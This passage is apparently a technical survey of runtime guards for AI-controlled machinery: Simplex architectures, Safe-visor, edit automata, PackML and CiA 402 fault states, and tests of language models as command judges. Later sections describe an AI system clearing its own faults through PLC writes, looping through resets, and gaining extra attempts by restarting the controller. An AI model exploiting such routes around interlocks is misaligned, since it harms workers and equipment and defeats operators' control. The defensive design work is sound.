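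*Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) defines a machine by seven parts. Loc is the list of modes, and Var is the list of continuous variables. Flow gives the equations for each mode, and Init specifies where the machine starts. Σ is the set of actions. Edge is the set of transitions, each of which has a condition and may reset some variables. Inv gives each mode an invariant, a condition that must hold while the machine stays in that mode.

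For the tank, the variables are the real level x and a timer t. In Ready, dx/dt = 0. In Filling, dx/dt = 2, and the invariant is x ≤ 88, which is a reading of 86%. The command "close inlet" moves the tank to a new mode, Closing, and sets t to zero. In Closing, dx/dt is still 2 and dt/dt = 1. After 3.5 seconds (the command delay plus the valve's travel time), the tank moves to Ready.

A state is now a mode and a value for each variable, so there are infinitely many states. The state can also change as time passes, without any command or event. The backward search found the discrete tank's safe states by deleting states one at a time, which cannot work when there are infinitely many. Instead, the engineer has to describe the safe states with a formula or cover them with a finite number of cells.

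### The recoverable region and the Simplex rule

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies all the safety constraints and operating limits. The recoverable states are a smaller set. Once the machine is in one of them, a trusted controller can keep it in that set from then on. For the tank, the trusted controller closes the inlet, and the recoverable states are those where L + 4.5r ≤ 95. A tank at 92% that is filling at 2% per second is admissible but not recoverable.

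The Simplex architecture uses this region to let an unverified controller, such as a neural network, run a machine. The trusted controller stands by, much like the backup controller of Abate and colleagues, and is usually slower or clumsier. A decision module chooses between them. In the version by Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, it works as follows in each control cycle:

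1. The unverified controller proposes an action.
2. The decision module predicts the state that the machine would reach under that action after a fixed look-ahead time.
3. If the predicted state is in the recoverable region of some trusted controller, the action goes ahead, and the module records which trusted controller that was.
4. If it is in none of these regions, the module discards the action and hands control to the trusted controller it recorded last.
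5. The trusted controller keeps control until the machine is back in a smaller inner region. The unverified controller then takes over again.

Before allowing each action, the module checks that a trusted controller could cope with the result, so it does not have to find a way to recover once the machine is in danger. This only works if the machine starts in a recoverable state and the predicted results are right.

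The inner region in step 5 stops control from flipping back and forth at the boundary. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes an earlier design that used a waiting time instead, so that the trusted controller could stabilise the machine before giving up control.

Other versions change the test in steps 2 and 3. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture* describes a common shortcut of shrinking the recoverable region by the most the state can change in one time step, then switching if the current state is outside the smaller region. Lowering the tank's threshold from 86% to 84% for a guard that checks once a second is an example. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) instead computes all the positions a vehicle could reach over a short horizon while it is driving. The safety controller takes over if any of these overlaps an obstacle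 or the positions an opponent's vehicle could reach.

Finding the recoverable region is most of the work. In *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*, Yang, Islam and colleagues identify it using mathematical proofs of safety called barrier certificates. Jäger and colleagues found the region for a delivery robot that was meant to stay within 1 metre of its path. They first proved that the trusted controller is stable in a small area around the path. Then they took a block of possible starting conditions and computed bounds on where the robot could go in 3.5 seconds. If the bounds showed that the robot would stay within 1 metre of the path and end up in the small area, they kept the block. Otherwise they split it and tested the pieces, down to a set depth. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for one configuration of the controller. At run time, the decision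 module mostly has to look up whether a predicted state lies in a block that passed.

### Correcting commands between two readings

A Simplex module temporarily replaces the whole controller. The enforcer, software developed by Sarwar and colleagues, instead corrects individual commands and can do so between two sensor readings. It uses a hybrid automaton as its safety rule and receives one command and one set of readings at each clock tick.

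The enforcer uses the current readings and the current mode's equations to project the system's state forward to the next tick, and looks for the first moment when the invariant would fail. For the tank, this is simple arithmetic. At a real level of 84% and an inflow of 2% per second, the Filling invariant fails in 2 seconds. For more complicated equations, the problem can be solved only for certain classes of hybrid automaton, and Sarwar and colleagues restrict their method to those.

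If the invariant holds and the automaton permits the command, the enforcer passes it on. If the automaton does not permit it at that moment, the enforcer holds the command and lets the previous action continue. When an invariant is about to fail, the enforcer first tries the held command, in case the automaton now permits it. If that doesn't work, or if there is no held command, the enforcer inserts some other action that the automaton permits.

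The algorithm does not rank the possible actions, so the quality of the correction depends on the engineer who wrote the automaton. The engineer also has to build the stopping distance into the invariants. If the Filling invariant were x ≤ 95, the enforcer would wait until 95% to insert "close inlet", which would be 3.5 seconds too late.

Sarwar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car with faulty cruise control. The car had to stay more than 10 metres behind another car driving at a constant 50 km/h. The simulated car started 95 metres behind at 10 m/s, and readings and commands came once a second. Without the enforcer, it eventually came closer than 10 metres.

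With the enforcer, the car's first command to accelerate arrived at 1 second, when the gap was 98.9 metres. The automaton permitted acceleration only above 100 metres, so the enforcer delayed the command until 1.29 seconds. At 5.22 seconds the gap fell below 100 metres again, with no command due until the next tick, and the enforcer inserted a command to maintain speed. It suppressed another acceleration at 9 seconds and inserted a deceleration at 10.67 seconds, when the gap was 70 metres. The run ended at 15 seconds with a gap of 55.6 metres. The enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average.

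This shows that the mechanism works, but it is a single simulated run in which the car in front never brakes. The corrections were also much stricter than the 10-metre rule required. When the enforcer delayed the first acceleration, the car was slower than the one in front and the gap was growing. Sarwar and colleagues give a formula for the highest safe speed at a given distance, based on braking at 6 m/s². At 98.9 metres the formula gives about 35 m/s, and the car was travelling at 10 m/s. The enforcer refused the command because the gap was in the wrong band, without considering speed, so it had the same weakness as named states. A hybrid automaton can use speed and distance together, but only if the engineer writes conditions that combine them.

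### Random disturbances

The tank so far has a fixed inflow. In a real supply line the pressure fluctuates, so there may be no level at which an overflow is impossible. In that case, the guard can only limit the probability of an overflow.

Zhong, Lavaei and colleagues (2021), in *Safe-visor Architecture for Sandboxing (AI-based) Unverified Controllers in Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, designed a guard for this case. It has a safety advisor, which is a fallback controller computed to make a violation as unlikely as possible, and a supervisor, which checks each command from the unverified controller. The designer chooses a number η and a finite number of time steps H. The architecture guarantees that

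P(the machine breaks the safety rule within H steps) ≤ η

Before accepting a command, the supervisor supposes that the safety advisor will control the machine from the next step until the end. Leaving aside some corrections for the accuracy of the model, it then estimates the risk as

1 − (chance of having stayed safe so far) × (chance of staying safe from here on)

and accepts the command only if the result is at most η. The first factor is the product of the chances at each past step, given the state and the action at the time. Risk that the unverified controller has already taken therefore counts against it. If η is 0.01 and earlier commands carried a combined risk of 0.006, the supervisor will accept a new command only if the remaining risk is about 0.004 or less. The probabilistic shields of Pranger and Könighofer, by contrast, apply their threshold afresh at every step.

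The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The designer must know the equations of the machine and the probability distribution of the disturbances, and each disturbance must be independent of the earlier ones. A pressure surge that lasts for a minute would violate this independence. The supervisor must also be able to measure the state, so systems with measurement error need other methods. Because the calculation uses a finite grid of states, the grid model must stay close to the full one. Zhong and colleagues require the outputs of the two models to differ by at most ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ at each step.

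The test used a simulated electric motor, with η set to 0.001. The motor's current and speed had to stay within limits for 7 minutes, and a tighter limit applied once the speed had come near its target. Two motors running at the same speed can therefore be under different limits, depending on whether they have already come near the target speed. The supervisor keeps track of this with a small finite-state machine. A controller trained by reinforcement learning broke the limits in every simulated run. With the Safe-visor architecture, every run stayed within them, and the supervisor still accepted 84.73% of the controller's commands.

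Simulated runs of the same equations confirm the calculation but don't test whether the equations fit a real motor. The acceptance rate also depends on the task. For 2,500 of the 21,000 steps, the controller's target speed was just inside the tighter limit, where random disturbances could easily push the motor over it. In a second simulation, of two cars with an η of 0.1, the controller chose its actions at random and the supervisor accepted only 27.27% of them.

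### When the machine differs from the model

Jäger and colleagues tested one decision module on a simulation that matched its model, on a more realistic simulation and on a real robot. In each case they made the unverified controller steer wrongly, for example by reversing its turns. The robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path.

In the matched simulation, looking ahead one control cycle (0.05 seconds) was enough. The largest deviation in 4,000 runs was 0.98 metres. The realistic simulation added wheel slip and sensor noise, which the model left out, and the same look-ahead let the robot stray more than 3 metres. The real robot strayed by up to 11 metres.

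| Look-ahead time | Largest deviation, matched simulation | Largest deviation, realistic simulation (circular path) | Largest deviation, real robot (circular paths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

The realistic simulation suggested that a look-ahead of 0.5 seconds would be enough, but the real robot still broke the limit three times at that setting. Only 0.75 seconds worked in every real test. The proof assumes that the wheels don't slip, so Jäger and colleagues found the extra margin by experiment. They say that including slip and actuator delay in the original calculation could replace this tuning. In a final test of only three runs, with a neural network driving and a look-ahead of 0.6 seconds, the robot stayed within about 0.4 metres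 of its path.

The tank is just as vulnerable. If someone fits a pump that delivers 3% per second and leaves the threshold at 86%, the level will reach 99.5%. One defence is to check whether the machine behaves as the model predicts. *RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) adds an uncertainty monitor to the Simplex architecture, so that either the monitor's output or the usual test of the recoverable region can trigger a switch. On the tank, a monitor could compare successive readings and close the inlet early if the level rises by 3 percentage points in a second when the model predicts 2.

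### Slow calculations and wide margins

A correct answer is useless if it arrives after the machine has left the recoverable region. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the Simplex guarantee holds only if the decision module and the safety controller both run in every control cycle, so an operating system fault that crashes either one breaks the guarantee.

Jäger and colleagues avoid most of the problem by doing the long calculation in advance. Over 81,749 cycles of 50 milliseconds each on the real robot, the decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. The worst case matters more than the average here, and they say it needs further analysis, because the module could take longer than the longest time observed in a test. An engineer who has an upper limit can add it to the tank's formula as another delay. A calculation that may take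 up to a second lowers the threshold from 86% to 84%.

Calculating in advance can take too much memory. In the two-car simulation, Zhong and colleagues estimated that a grid for the original three-variable model would have a million states and need about 149,000 gigabytes. They reduced the model to one variable, and its grid needed 101 states and about 1.5 megabytes. For the motor, a finer grid gave a tighter bound on the risk but made each check slower.

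Another option is an anytime algorithm, which produces a rough answer quickly and improves it while time remains. *Online Reachability Analysis and Space Convexification for Autonomous Racing* (2023) uses one to compute the states a race car could reach. The algorithm always overestimates this set, so that no reachable state is left out. Stopping early is therefore safe if the model is accurate, but the set is larger than necessary, so the guard will reject more actions.

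A common complaint about these methods is that their margins are too large. According to Zhong and colleagues, the recoverable region in the original Simplex design is usually very conservative and restricts the better controller unnecessarily. Jäger and colleagues tried to reduce the margin by using two trusted controllers and considering only the bends ahead on the path. In the matched simulation, their module still took over when the robot was on average 0.44 metres off its path, less than half the permitted distance. With the slower trusted controller alone, the average was 0.41 metres, so adding the second controller gained only 0.03 metres. On the real robot, all three violations at 0.5 seconds happened with the two controllers combined.

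Margins grow quickly when an engineer assumes the worst case for every delay. Suppose the tank's sensor may lag by up to 3 seconds and an old valve may take 6 seconds to shut. If the tank fills at 2% per second, the guard must close the inlet at 95 − 2 × 9.5 = 76%. With the usual delays, the tank stops at 85%, so a recipe that needs 90% can't finish. Slowing the pump near the top recovers most of the lost range. At 0.5% per second, the same worst-case delays give a threshold of 90.25%, so a guard that can replace "fill" with "fill slowly" can let the recipe finish.

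## Refusals, substitute commands, fault states and resets

A guard can deal with a bad command in several ways, such as slowing a fill instead of refusing it. Each leaves the machine in a different state.

| Response | Example on the mixing tank | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | Cut off the AI system after it sends "heater on" while the tank is Empty | Nobody may be left to close an open valve |
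| Suppress | Drop "heater on" and keep accepting other commands | The machine carries on with whatever it was doing |
| Insert | Send "close inlet" at 86%, although nobody asked for it | A wrong sensed state leads to a wrong insertion |
| Replace | Turn "fill to 98%" into "fill to 90%" | The AI system may plan as if its own command had gone through |
| Delay | Hold "heater on" until the level reaches 20% | The command may be stale by the time the guard releases it |

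### What halting can enforce

The theory of these powers comes from computer security. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that follow a program step by step and terminate it when it is about to break a rule. He models them as security automata, state machines that take each attempted step as input. The monitor terminates the program if the automaton has no transition for the step. One of his examples forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file. The automaton has one state for "no file read" and another for "file read", and the second has no transition for sending. The mixing tank's table works in much the same way, except that the guard refuses one command and the AI system keeps running.

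Halting can enforce a rule only if three conditions hold. The rule must judge each run of the program by itself, without comparing it to other possible runs. Any run that breaks the rule must do so after a finite number of steps. And no later step may repair a violation, because the program might end before that step comes. With P for the rule, τ for a partial run and σ for any continuation, this last condition is

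if P(τ) is false, then P(τσ) is false

Rules that meet all three conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happens, as in "The heater never runs below 20%." The rule "Every batch is eventually drained" is not a safety property, because however long a batch has been in the tank, someone could still drain it. A monitor that can only halt the AI system cannot enforce this rule, because it cannot make anyone drain the batch.

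Halting can't enforce every safety property either. Schneider gives the example of a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. A monitor can stop the program, but time keeps passing, so the wait can still exceed the limit. Halting would work if the limit were a number of program steps, because a halted program takes no more steps.

He nevertheless saw no obstacle to using security automata in safety-critical systems. That seems optimistic for machinery, where many rules require an action within seconds. When the tank is filling, the inlet has to close before the level gets too high, and terminating the AI system leaves the inlet open.

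One clear advantage of halting is that monitors that use it combine easily. Two of them running side by side enforce the rules of both. Supervisors that rely on forcing events can lose this property, as Reniers and Cai showed with an example of two individually safe supervisors.

### Suppression, insertion and edit automata

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) treats the monitor as an editor of the program's actions. Like Schneider's monitors, a truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop single actions, and an insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions. An edit automaton can do all three.

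A monitor should be sound and transparent. It is sound if its output always obeys the rule, and transparent if it preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the rule. Like the nonblocking requirement, transparency rules out a guard that refuses everything.

In one example, a program acquires a resource, uses it up to twice and releases it, but the rule allows only one use. A truncation automaton can halt the program at the second use, but then nothing releases the resource. A suppression automaton drops the second use and lets the release through. An insertion automaton adds the release itself and then halts the program. On a machine, the release could be the command that closes a valve, so truncation could leave the valve open.

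The main results depend on how strictly transparency applies. Under what Ligatti and colleagues call precise enforcement, the monitor must pass each action of a valid run before it processes the next. If the program may attempt any sequence of actions, all four kinds of automaton can enforce exactly the same rules, the safety properties, despite their different powers. To see why, suppose that a partial run breaks a rule but one more action would repair it. The monitor has to change the partial run in case the program ends there. If the program then sends the repairing action, the monitor has altered a valid run, which precise enforcement forbids.

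Effective enforcement is looser because it accepts any output equivalent to the input. An edit automaton can then enforce every rule by holding back all actions until the run so far is valid, then releasing them together. For example, in a market where customers must pay for the apples they take, the automaton can hold whichever of "take" and "pay" comes first until the other arrives, then release both.

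Neither result applies directly to the tank. If a guard held back "open drain" until "close drain" arrived and then released both at once, nothing would drain. A machine command's meaning depends partly on its timing, and Ligatti and colleagues recommend the precise definition where delay changes the meaning.

But the proof that all four automata are equal under that definition assumes that the monitor can block every step, and a monitor cannot block a rising level. In the calculation for the filling tank, there was no solution for a guard that could only refuse commands, but there was one for a guard that could close the inlet. Inserting commands is therefore most valuable when the machine keeps changing without further commands.

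### When the machine needs a command now

The effect of dropping a command depends on the machine. The tank's valves stay where they are until another command arrives, but a car approaching an obstacle needs a steering command immediately. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an enforcer cannot halt the environment, so it must immediately pass the agent's action or replace it. Su (2025), in *Runtime Enforcement of CPS against STL*, rules out both delaying reactions and terminating the system.

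The enforcer of Sarwar and colleagues delays commands, but the previous action continues in the meantime, so the car always has an instruction to follow. This works well when the previous action is still safe, but not if the car was already accelerating towards another vehicle.

On a PLC, the end of the scan is a convenient point to replace a refused command. In *Runtime Enforcement of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2021), when a violation occurs during a scan, the monitor suppresses all the controller's remaining actions in that scan and inserts a safe sequence before letting the scan finish. *A process calculus approach to correctness enforcement of PLCs (full version)* (2020) also restricts insertions to the end of the scan, whereas the original edit automata can insert actions at any moment. The machine then waits less than one scan for a safe command, if an engineer has specified one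 for that situation.

Pandya, Bland and colleagues, in *From Refusal to Recovery* (2026), compared refusal with substitution in a simulated car. A language model steered the car using a text description of nearby obstacles. A run failed if the car hit something or left the road. One guard, a version of the content filter LlamaGuard retrained for driving, predicted whether the next action would cause a failure and ended the run if so. The other, ReGuard, predicted whether the car could still avoid failure later. If it could not, ReGuard substituted a steering command from a learned recovery policy.

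The stop-only guard had the lowest failure rate with all three driving models, but the cars reached their goal no more often than without a guard. Pandya and colleagues attribute the low failure rate to switching off the simulation before the crash, which is impossible with a real car. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

Adding a recovery policy to the stop-only guard hardly helped. One such policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove the whole way, but as a fallback it usually took over too late. The guard had learned to detect actions that lead straight to a crash, but not the earlier actions that make one unavoidable. The mixing tank's table has the same weakness at 94%.

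ReGuard is far from a proof of safety. When it did all the driving, it reached the goal in 77.3% of runs and failed in 18.8%. A comparison guard with access to the simulator's true state failed in 13.2%. ReGuard also identified only 56% of the actions after which its own recovery would fail, so it overestimated how often it could rescue the car. A shield computed from an accurate model would not have this weakness, but it would need someone to supply that model.

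In another experiment, the guard could only advise a simulated human driver, played by a language model. When the driver had no special instructions, the advice cut the failure rate from 54.7% to 25.4%. The rate fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%, when the driver heeded only advice that seemed urgent. Real operators may behave differently, but how well a guard works when it can only raise an alarm depends on how the operator responds.

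### Correcting inputs as well as outputs

So far the guard has edited only the commands sent to the machine. *Runtime Enforcement of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pinisetty, Roop and colleagues, 2017) proposes bidirectional enforcement, which also edits what the controller receives. In its main example, an enforcer sits between a heart and a pacemaker. In every cycle, the enforcer corrects the signals sensed from the heart if necessary and passes them to the pacemaker, then does the same with the pacemaker's pulses to the heart. It must do both within the cycle, so it cannot store signals for later.

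The pacemaker's rules show why an enforcer must be able to send commands as well as suppress them. The pacemaker must not stimulate the upper and lower chambers of the heart at the same time, and the lower chambers must not beat too soon or too late after their previous beat. An enforcer can prevent an early pulse by dropping it, but dropping every doubtful pulse could kill the patient. If the maximum interval is about to run out and neither the heart nor the pacemaker has produced a beat, the enforcer has to send a pulse itself.

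The enforcer counts time in cycles, so an engineer has to convert each interval by dividing it by the worst-case reaction time. For example, if the maximum interval is 1,000 milliseconds and a cycle may take 30, the result is 33.3 cycles. Rounding up to 34 would allow 1,020 milliseconds and break the rule, so the engineer has to round a maximum down. A minimum interval has to be rounded up.

Correcting inputs is useful when several sources give conflicting instructions. If a car's controller receives "brake" and "cruise" together, Pinisetty and colleagues' enforcer passes on "brake" and removes "cruise", so nobody has to prove that the controller would handle the combination correctly. They also suggest suppressing malicious inputs, for example when an attacker tries to take over an unmanned aircraft. On the mixing tank, if an operator has just pressed "drain", a guard could remove the AI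 system's "open inlet" before it reaches the PLC program.

Editing sensor readings is riskier. Suppose the tank's level reading drops from 60% to 5% between two scans. No drain works that fast, so the guard could treat the drop as a sensor glitch and pass on the earlier 60%. But if the liquid escaped because the tank split open, the controller now has a false reading. The guard should at least keep the original 5% reading and enter Fault if the discrepancy persists.

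### A motor drive in Fault: CiA 402

Two industrial standards show what engineers do after a guard stops something. CiA 402, a device profile from the trade association CAN in Automation, gives motor drives from different manufacturers a common state machine. The controller commands the drive by setting bits in a 16-bit number called the controlword, and the drive reports its state in another number, the statusword.

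Suppose a drive is turning a conveyor when it detects excessive current. It enters the Fault reaction active state, carries out its configured reaction, such as braking the motor, and then moves automatically to Fault. An AI system finds the conveyor stopped and sends "enable operation", the command that normally starts the motor. The profile has no transition out of Fault for that command, so the drive stays in Fault.

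| Command | Low byte of the controlword | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Enable operation | 0000 1111 | Fault (no change) |
| Fault reset | Leftmost bit changes from 0 to 1 | Switch on disabled, if the fault has gone |
| Shutdown | 0000 0110 | Ready to switch on |
| Switch on | 0000 0111 | Switched on |
| Enable operation | 0000 1111 | Operation enabled |

The name "shutdown" is confusing because, after a reset, the command is a step towards operation. Some drives combine the last two steps.

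The failed command may look successful to the AI system, because the write to the controlword went through and reading the controlword back would return the value written. Only the statusword shows that the drive is still in Fault. An AI system that checks its writes but not the resulting state could go on to load a conveyor that isn't moving.

The reset reacts to its bit changing from 0 to 1, so a controller that leaves the bit at 1 cannot clear each new fault as it occurs. After a successful reset, the drive is in the Switch on disabled state, where "enable operation" has no effect. A command left over from before the fault can't restart the motor, because the controller must first send "shutdown", which requires a different value.

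The profile protects the drive's sequence and little else. It has no state to represent a worker reaching into the conveyor. A controller with write access can send all four commands in a fraction of a second, so the machine's other interlocks have to check that a restart is acceptable.

### Abort, clear, reset and start: PackML

PackML describes a whole machine instead of a single motor. The Organization for Machine Automation and Control, an industry group, developed it for packaging lines, and the International Society of Automation publishes it as a technical report. The machine stays in a waiting state, such as Stopped, Idle or Aborted, until it receives a command or something goes wrong. In an acting state, such as Clearing or Resetting, it carries out a procedure and moves to another state when it finishes.

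Suppose a box jams while the machine is in Execute, its normal production state. A detected fault or an "abort" command takes the machine to Aborting, where it stops rapidly, and then to Aborted. If an AI system sends "start" or "reset" now, the command has no effect. The machine accepts "clear", which takes it through Clearing to Stopped. "Reset" then takes it through Resetting to Idle, the only state from which "start" takes it through Starting back to Execute.

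Restarting after an abort therefore takes three commands. "Clear" deals with the fault, "reset" prepares the machine to run, and "start" begins production. An ordinary "stop" leads through Stopping to Stopped, so the machine needs no "clear" afterwards. A factory can thus let an AI system stop, reset and start the machine between ordinary batches, and reserve "clear" for a person who has looked at the jam.

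The acting states are also good places for checks. If a gripper cannot find its home position during Resetting, the program should not let the machine reach Idle. PackML leaves these checks to the manufacturer, so two machines with identical state names may check different things.

### Latching and the right to reset

Aborted and Fault are latched states, meaning they persist after their cause has disappeared. Suppose the mixing tank is heating at a level reading of 21% when the liquid sloshes and the reading dips to 18%. The guard switches off the heater, and a second later the reading is back at 21%. Without a latch, the heater could come back on at once and go off at the next dip, perhaps dozens of times a minute. It might also restart while a technician was investigating why it had stopped. With a latch, the tank stays in Fault until someone or something sends a valid reset.

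A reset needs entry conditions, which the tank's table abbreviates as "reset checks passed". For this tank, they should include position switches showing both valves shut, no current in the heater, a plausible level reading, and confirmation that the original cause of the fault is gone. If any check fails, the tank remains in Fault. The guard should also discard any commands it was holding when the fault occurred, because an old "heater on" could otherwise take effect after the reset.

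The reset takes the tank to Ready with the heater off, even if the heater was on before the fault. The reset allows a new start, but starting takes a separate command. ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, also requires a separate start command before a machine can move after a manual reset. The reset must be a deliberate action on a separate device, and the person pressing the button should be outside the danger zone and able to see that nobody is inside it.

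Who may clear a fault should depend on what must be confirmed first. Software can confirm that a network connection has returned, but it may not be able to confirm that a worker has left a fenced area unless sensors cover the whole area. Without that coverage, a person at the machine should clear the fault. After a part fails, whoever inspected or replaced it should decide whether to clear the fault.

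### If the AI system can clear its own faults

An AI system with a general tool for writing PLC values may be able to reset faults even if nobody decided to allow it, because the reset is often a value in the controller. The language model on Hofmann and colleagues' coating machine started sequences by writing to a variable, and a fault reset could work the same way. To prevent this, developers have to explicitly restrict which values the model may write.

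A system that has a task to finish and access to the reset can easily fall into a loop of reset, retry and fault. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the tank's inlet pump has jammed. Each attempt to start it heats the motor winding by 15°C before the drive trips, and the winding cools by 3°C before the next attempt. After ten attempts, the winding is 123°C hotter than when it started. Every reset passes its checks because the valves are shut, the level is plausible and the current has dropped to zero, but none of the checks covers the repeated starts that make another attempt dangerous.

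The remedy is to make the number of attempts part of the machine state. For example, after two failed attempts the tank could enter a lockout state that the AI system cannot end. A successful reset alone must not return the counter to zero, since every reset succeeds in the jammed-pump example. The counter could return to zero after an hour of normal operation or when a person clears it. It should also keep its value through a power cut, or the AI system could get more attempts by restarting the controller.

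Banning all automatic resets would be excessive. Remote equipment may be hours from the nearest technician, and many faults are brief. An operator who clears 50 false alarms in a shift will probably stop investigating them, and a program that checks four readings before each reset may be more careful.

Electricity companies have used limited automatic recovery on overhead lines for decades. When a branch touches a line, a device called a recloser cuts the current, waits and reconnects. Often the branch has fallen away by then. If the fault returns several times, the recloser leaves the line disconnected until someone resets it. Companies also disable automatic reconnection when crews are working on a line or wildfire risk is high, so permission to retry depends on the state of the line and its surroundings.

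A similar policy could work for the tank. If the level signal disappears for two seconds, the tank enters Fault. When the signal returns at almost the same value, the guard could allow an automatic reset, perhaps up to twice an hour. If a reading contradicts the valve positions, the reset should wait for a person because the cause is still unknown.

### Safe states that keep running

In the tank's Fault state everything is off, which is reasonable for a heater and two valves but would be disastrous for some other equipment. When an earthquake struck Japan in March 2011, the three operating reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant shut down automatically. Their fuel kept producing heat, as nuclear fuel always does after shutdown. The tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling, and all three cores melted.

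Chemical reactors that produce their own heat pose the same problem on a smaller scale. If a fault stops the feed, the stirrer and the coolant pump together, the material already inside can go on reacting and overheat. The safe state usually has the feed shut, the coolant flowing and the stirrer turning. In the fault state, the guard must refuse "coolant pump off" and may have to insert "coolant pump on". Since cooling takes power and water, the engineer also has to consider what happens when those fail.

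An aircraft in flight cannot respond to a fault by stopping. A guard can instead transfer control from the AI system to a simpler autopilot that holds the aircraft level. This works only until the fuel runs out, so level flight is not really a safe state. The guard also needs a plan for landing, which has to start while there is enough fuel to complete it.

Even ordinary machinery can be stopped in several ways. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes cutting the power immediately from using power to brake the machine and then cutting it. If the guard cuts the power immediately, a heavy saw blade may coast for minutes, whereas braking with the motor may stop it in seconds. Cutting the power to a hoist without a mechanical brake would drop its load.

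### Why a stop should not wait for start checks

A guard that wrongly refuses to start the heater delays the batch, but one that wrongly refuses to switch it off may let the tank burn out. The two kinds of command therefore need different rules when information is missing. If the level sensor stops responding, "heater on" must wait because it requires a level of at least 20%. "Heater off" needs no level reading, and a guard that required a valid one would keep the heater running while nobody knows how much liquid covers it.

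The six-state table refuses "heater off" outside Heating and "close inlet" in Ready. A better table would permit both commands in every state. When the heater is already off, "heater off" does nothing.

The industrial designs favour stopping. IEC 60204-1 requires stop functions to override the related start functions. PackML accepts "abort" in every state except those that are already part of an abort. In CiA 402, a controlword of all zeros removes power from the motor, while starting it takes a series of specific values. An emergency stop button should act through its own safety circuit, so that it works even if the AI system, the network and the guard all fail.

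A command's name doesn't reliably show whether it can skip the usual checks. "Coolant pump off" sounds like a stop command but can cause an explosion, so it needs at least the same checks as a start command. "Open drain" may be the only command that prevents an overflow. An engineer has to decide which commands move each machine towards its safe state, and exempt only those from the usual checks.

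The exemption for stop commands also makes it easy for a hostile or confused AI system to halt production repeatedly. The factory can respond by limiting restarts or disconnecting the system. Making the stop harder to trigger would protect output but put the equipment and the people near it at greater risk.

### A fault state with no way out

The mixing tank can keep filling after it enters its Fault state. Suppose the tank is filling at 0.5% per second and the inlet valve jams open. When the level reaches 95%, the tank enters Fault. The PLC commands both valves to shut and the heater to switch off, but the inlet stays open and the level continues to rise.

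The AI system now sends "open drain", which is the right command. The guard refuses it because the Fault state permits only a reset. A reset fails because the inlet is still open. Ten seconds after entering the Fault state, the tank overflows, although every component except the valve has worked as designed.

In a milder version, the valve finally shuts at 96%. If the reset checks require a level below 95%, the tank cannot leave Fault until someone drains it, and the guard blocks draining until the tank has left Fault. Nothing overflows, but the tank is stuck. Someone will eventually open the drain by hand or disable the guard, and may leave the guard disabled.

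The engineer can avoid both problems by adding a separate state for high-level faults, in which the PLC automatically opens the drain and closes it again when the level falls to, say, 80%. This works only if the drain can remove liquid at least as fast as the inlet supplies it, and if the liquid has somewhere to go. If the liquid is hot or corrosive, the tank may need a dump vessel, or a second shut-off valve upstream so that the tank doesn't have to drain.

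The calculation of permitted commands would have found both problems if the model had included what can happen after a fault, rather than ending at a single Fault state. With the inlet jammed open, the rising level is an uncontrollable event that leads from Fault to an overflow, so the calculation would mark Fault as bad unless the guard could force the drain open. The tank stuck at 96% would fail the requirement that the machine can always finish its work.

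## Tests of language models with and without a state check

Writing a transition table is tedious, so a developer might prefer to use a language model as the guard. The model would read each command and answer "allow" or "deny". Taukoor and colleagues tested this idea and proved that it can't work if the model receives only the text of the command.

### Why the text of a command is not enough

Suppose the correct answer to command c is "allow" in machine state s₁ and "deny" in state s₂. A judge whose answer depends only on the command's text gives the same answer in both states, so it either wrongly allows c in s₂ or wrongly denies it in s₁.

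Answering at random does no better on average. If the judge answers "allow" with probability q, it is right in s₁ with probability q and in s₂ with probability 1 − q. Out of two answers, the expected number of correct ones is

q + (1 − q) = 1

whatever the value of q. The judge can still get both right by luck. If its two answers are independent, the chance of this is q(1 − q), which is never more than one in four.

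The main example is the command "Set machine speed to 100 RPM" for a machine with a light curtain. The machine's speed must be zero while something interrupts the beam. The right answer is therefore "allow" if the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, and "deny" if someone is reaching through the beam. Adding this rule to the model's prompt doesn't help, because the rule depends on the state of the curtain, which the prompt still leaves out.

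The proof holds for any model, however capable. A good model might sensibly reply with a request to check whether the curtain is clear, but the decision would still have to wait for the reading.

### Fifteen pairs of machine states

Taukoor and colleagues wrote 15 test pairs for a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. Each pair combines one command with two machine states that require opposite answers. In 12 of the pairs, the states differ in only one variable. For example, "Switch the heater on" is acceptable when the tank is at 40°C but not at 92°C. A model scored a point only if it answered both halves of a pair correctly, so a model that refused everything scored nothing.

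The test used four open-weight models with 7 to 24 billion parameters. Each model received the command alone, then with the machine's rules, and finally with both the rules and the state values. The researchers asked each question five times and used the most common answer. There were 50 questions, including some cases outside the pairs. The right answer was "deny" for 33 and "allow" for 17.

| Model | Pairs right, command only | Pairs right, with rules | Pairs right, with rules and state | Unsafe commands allowed, with state | Safe commands refused, with state |
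|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 0 | 13 | 1 of 33 | 1 of 17 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 | 1 | 11 | 4 of 33 | 3 of 17 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 | 0 | 4 | 20 of 33 | 2 of 17 |
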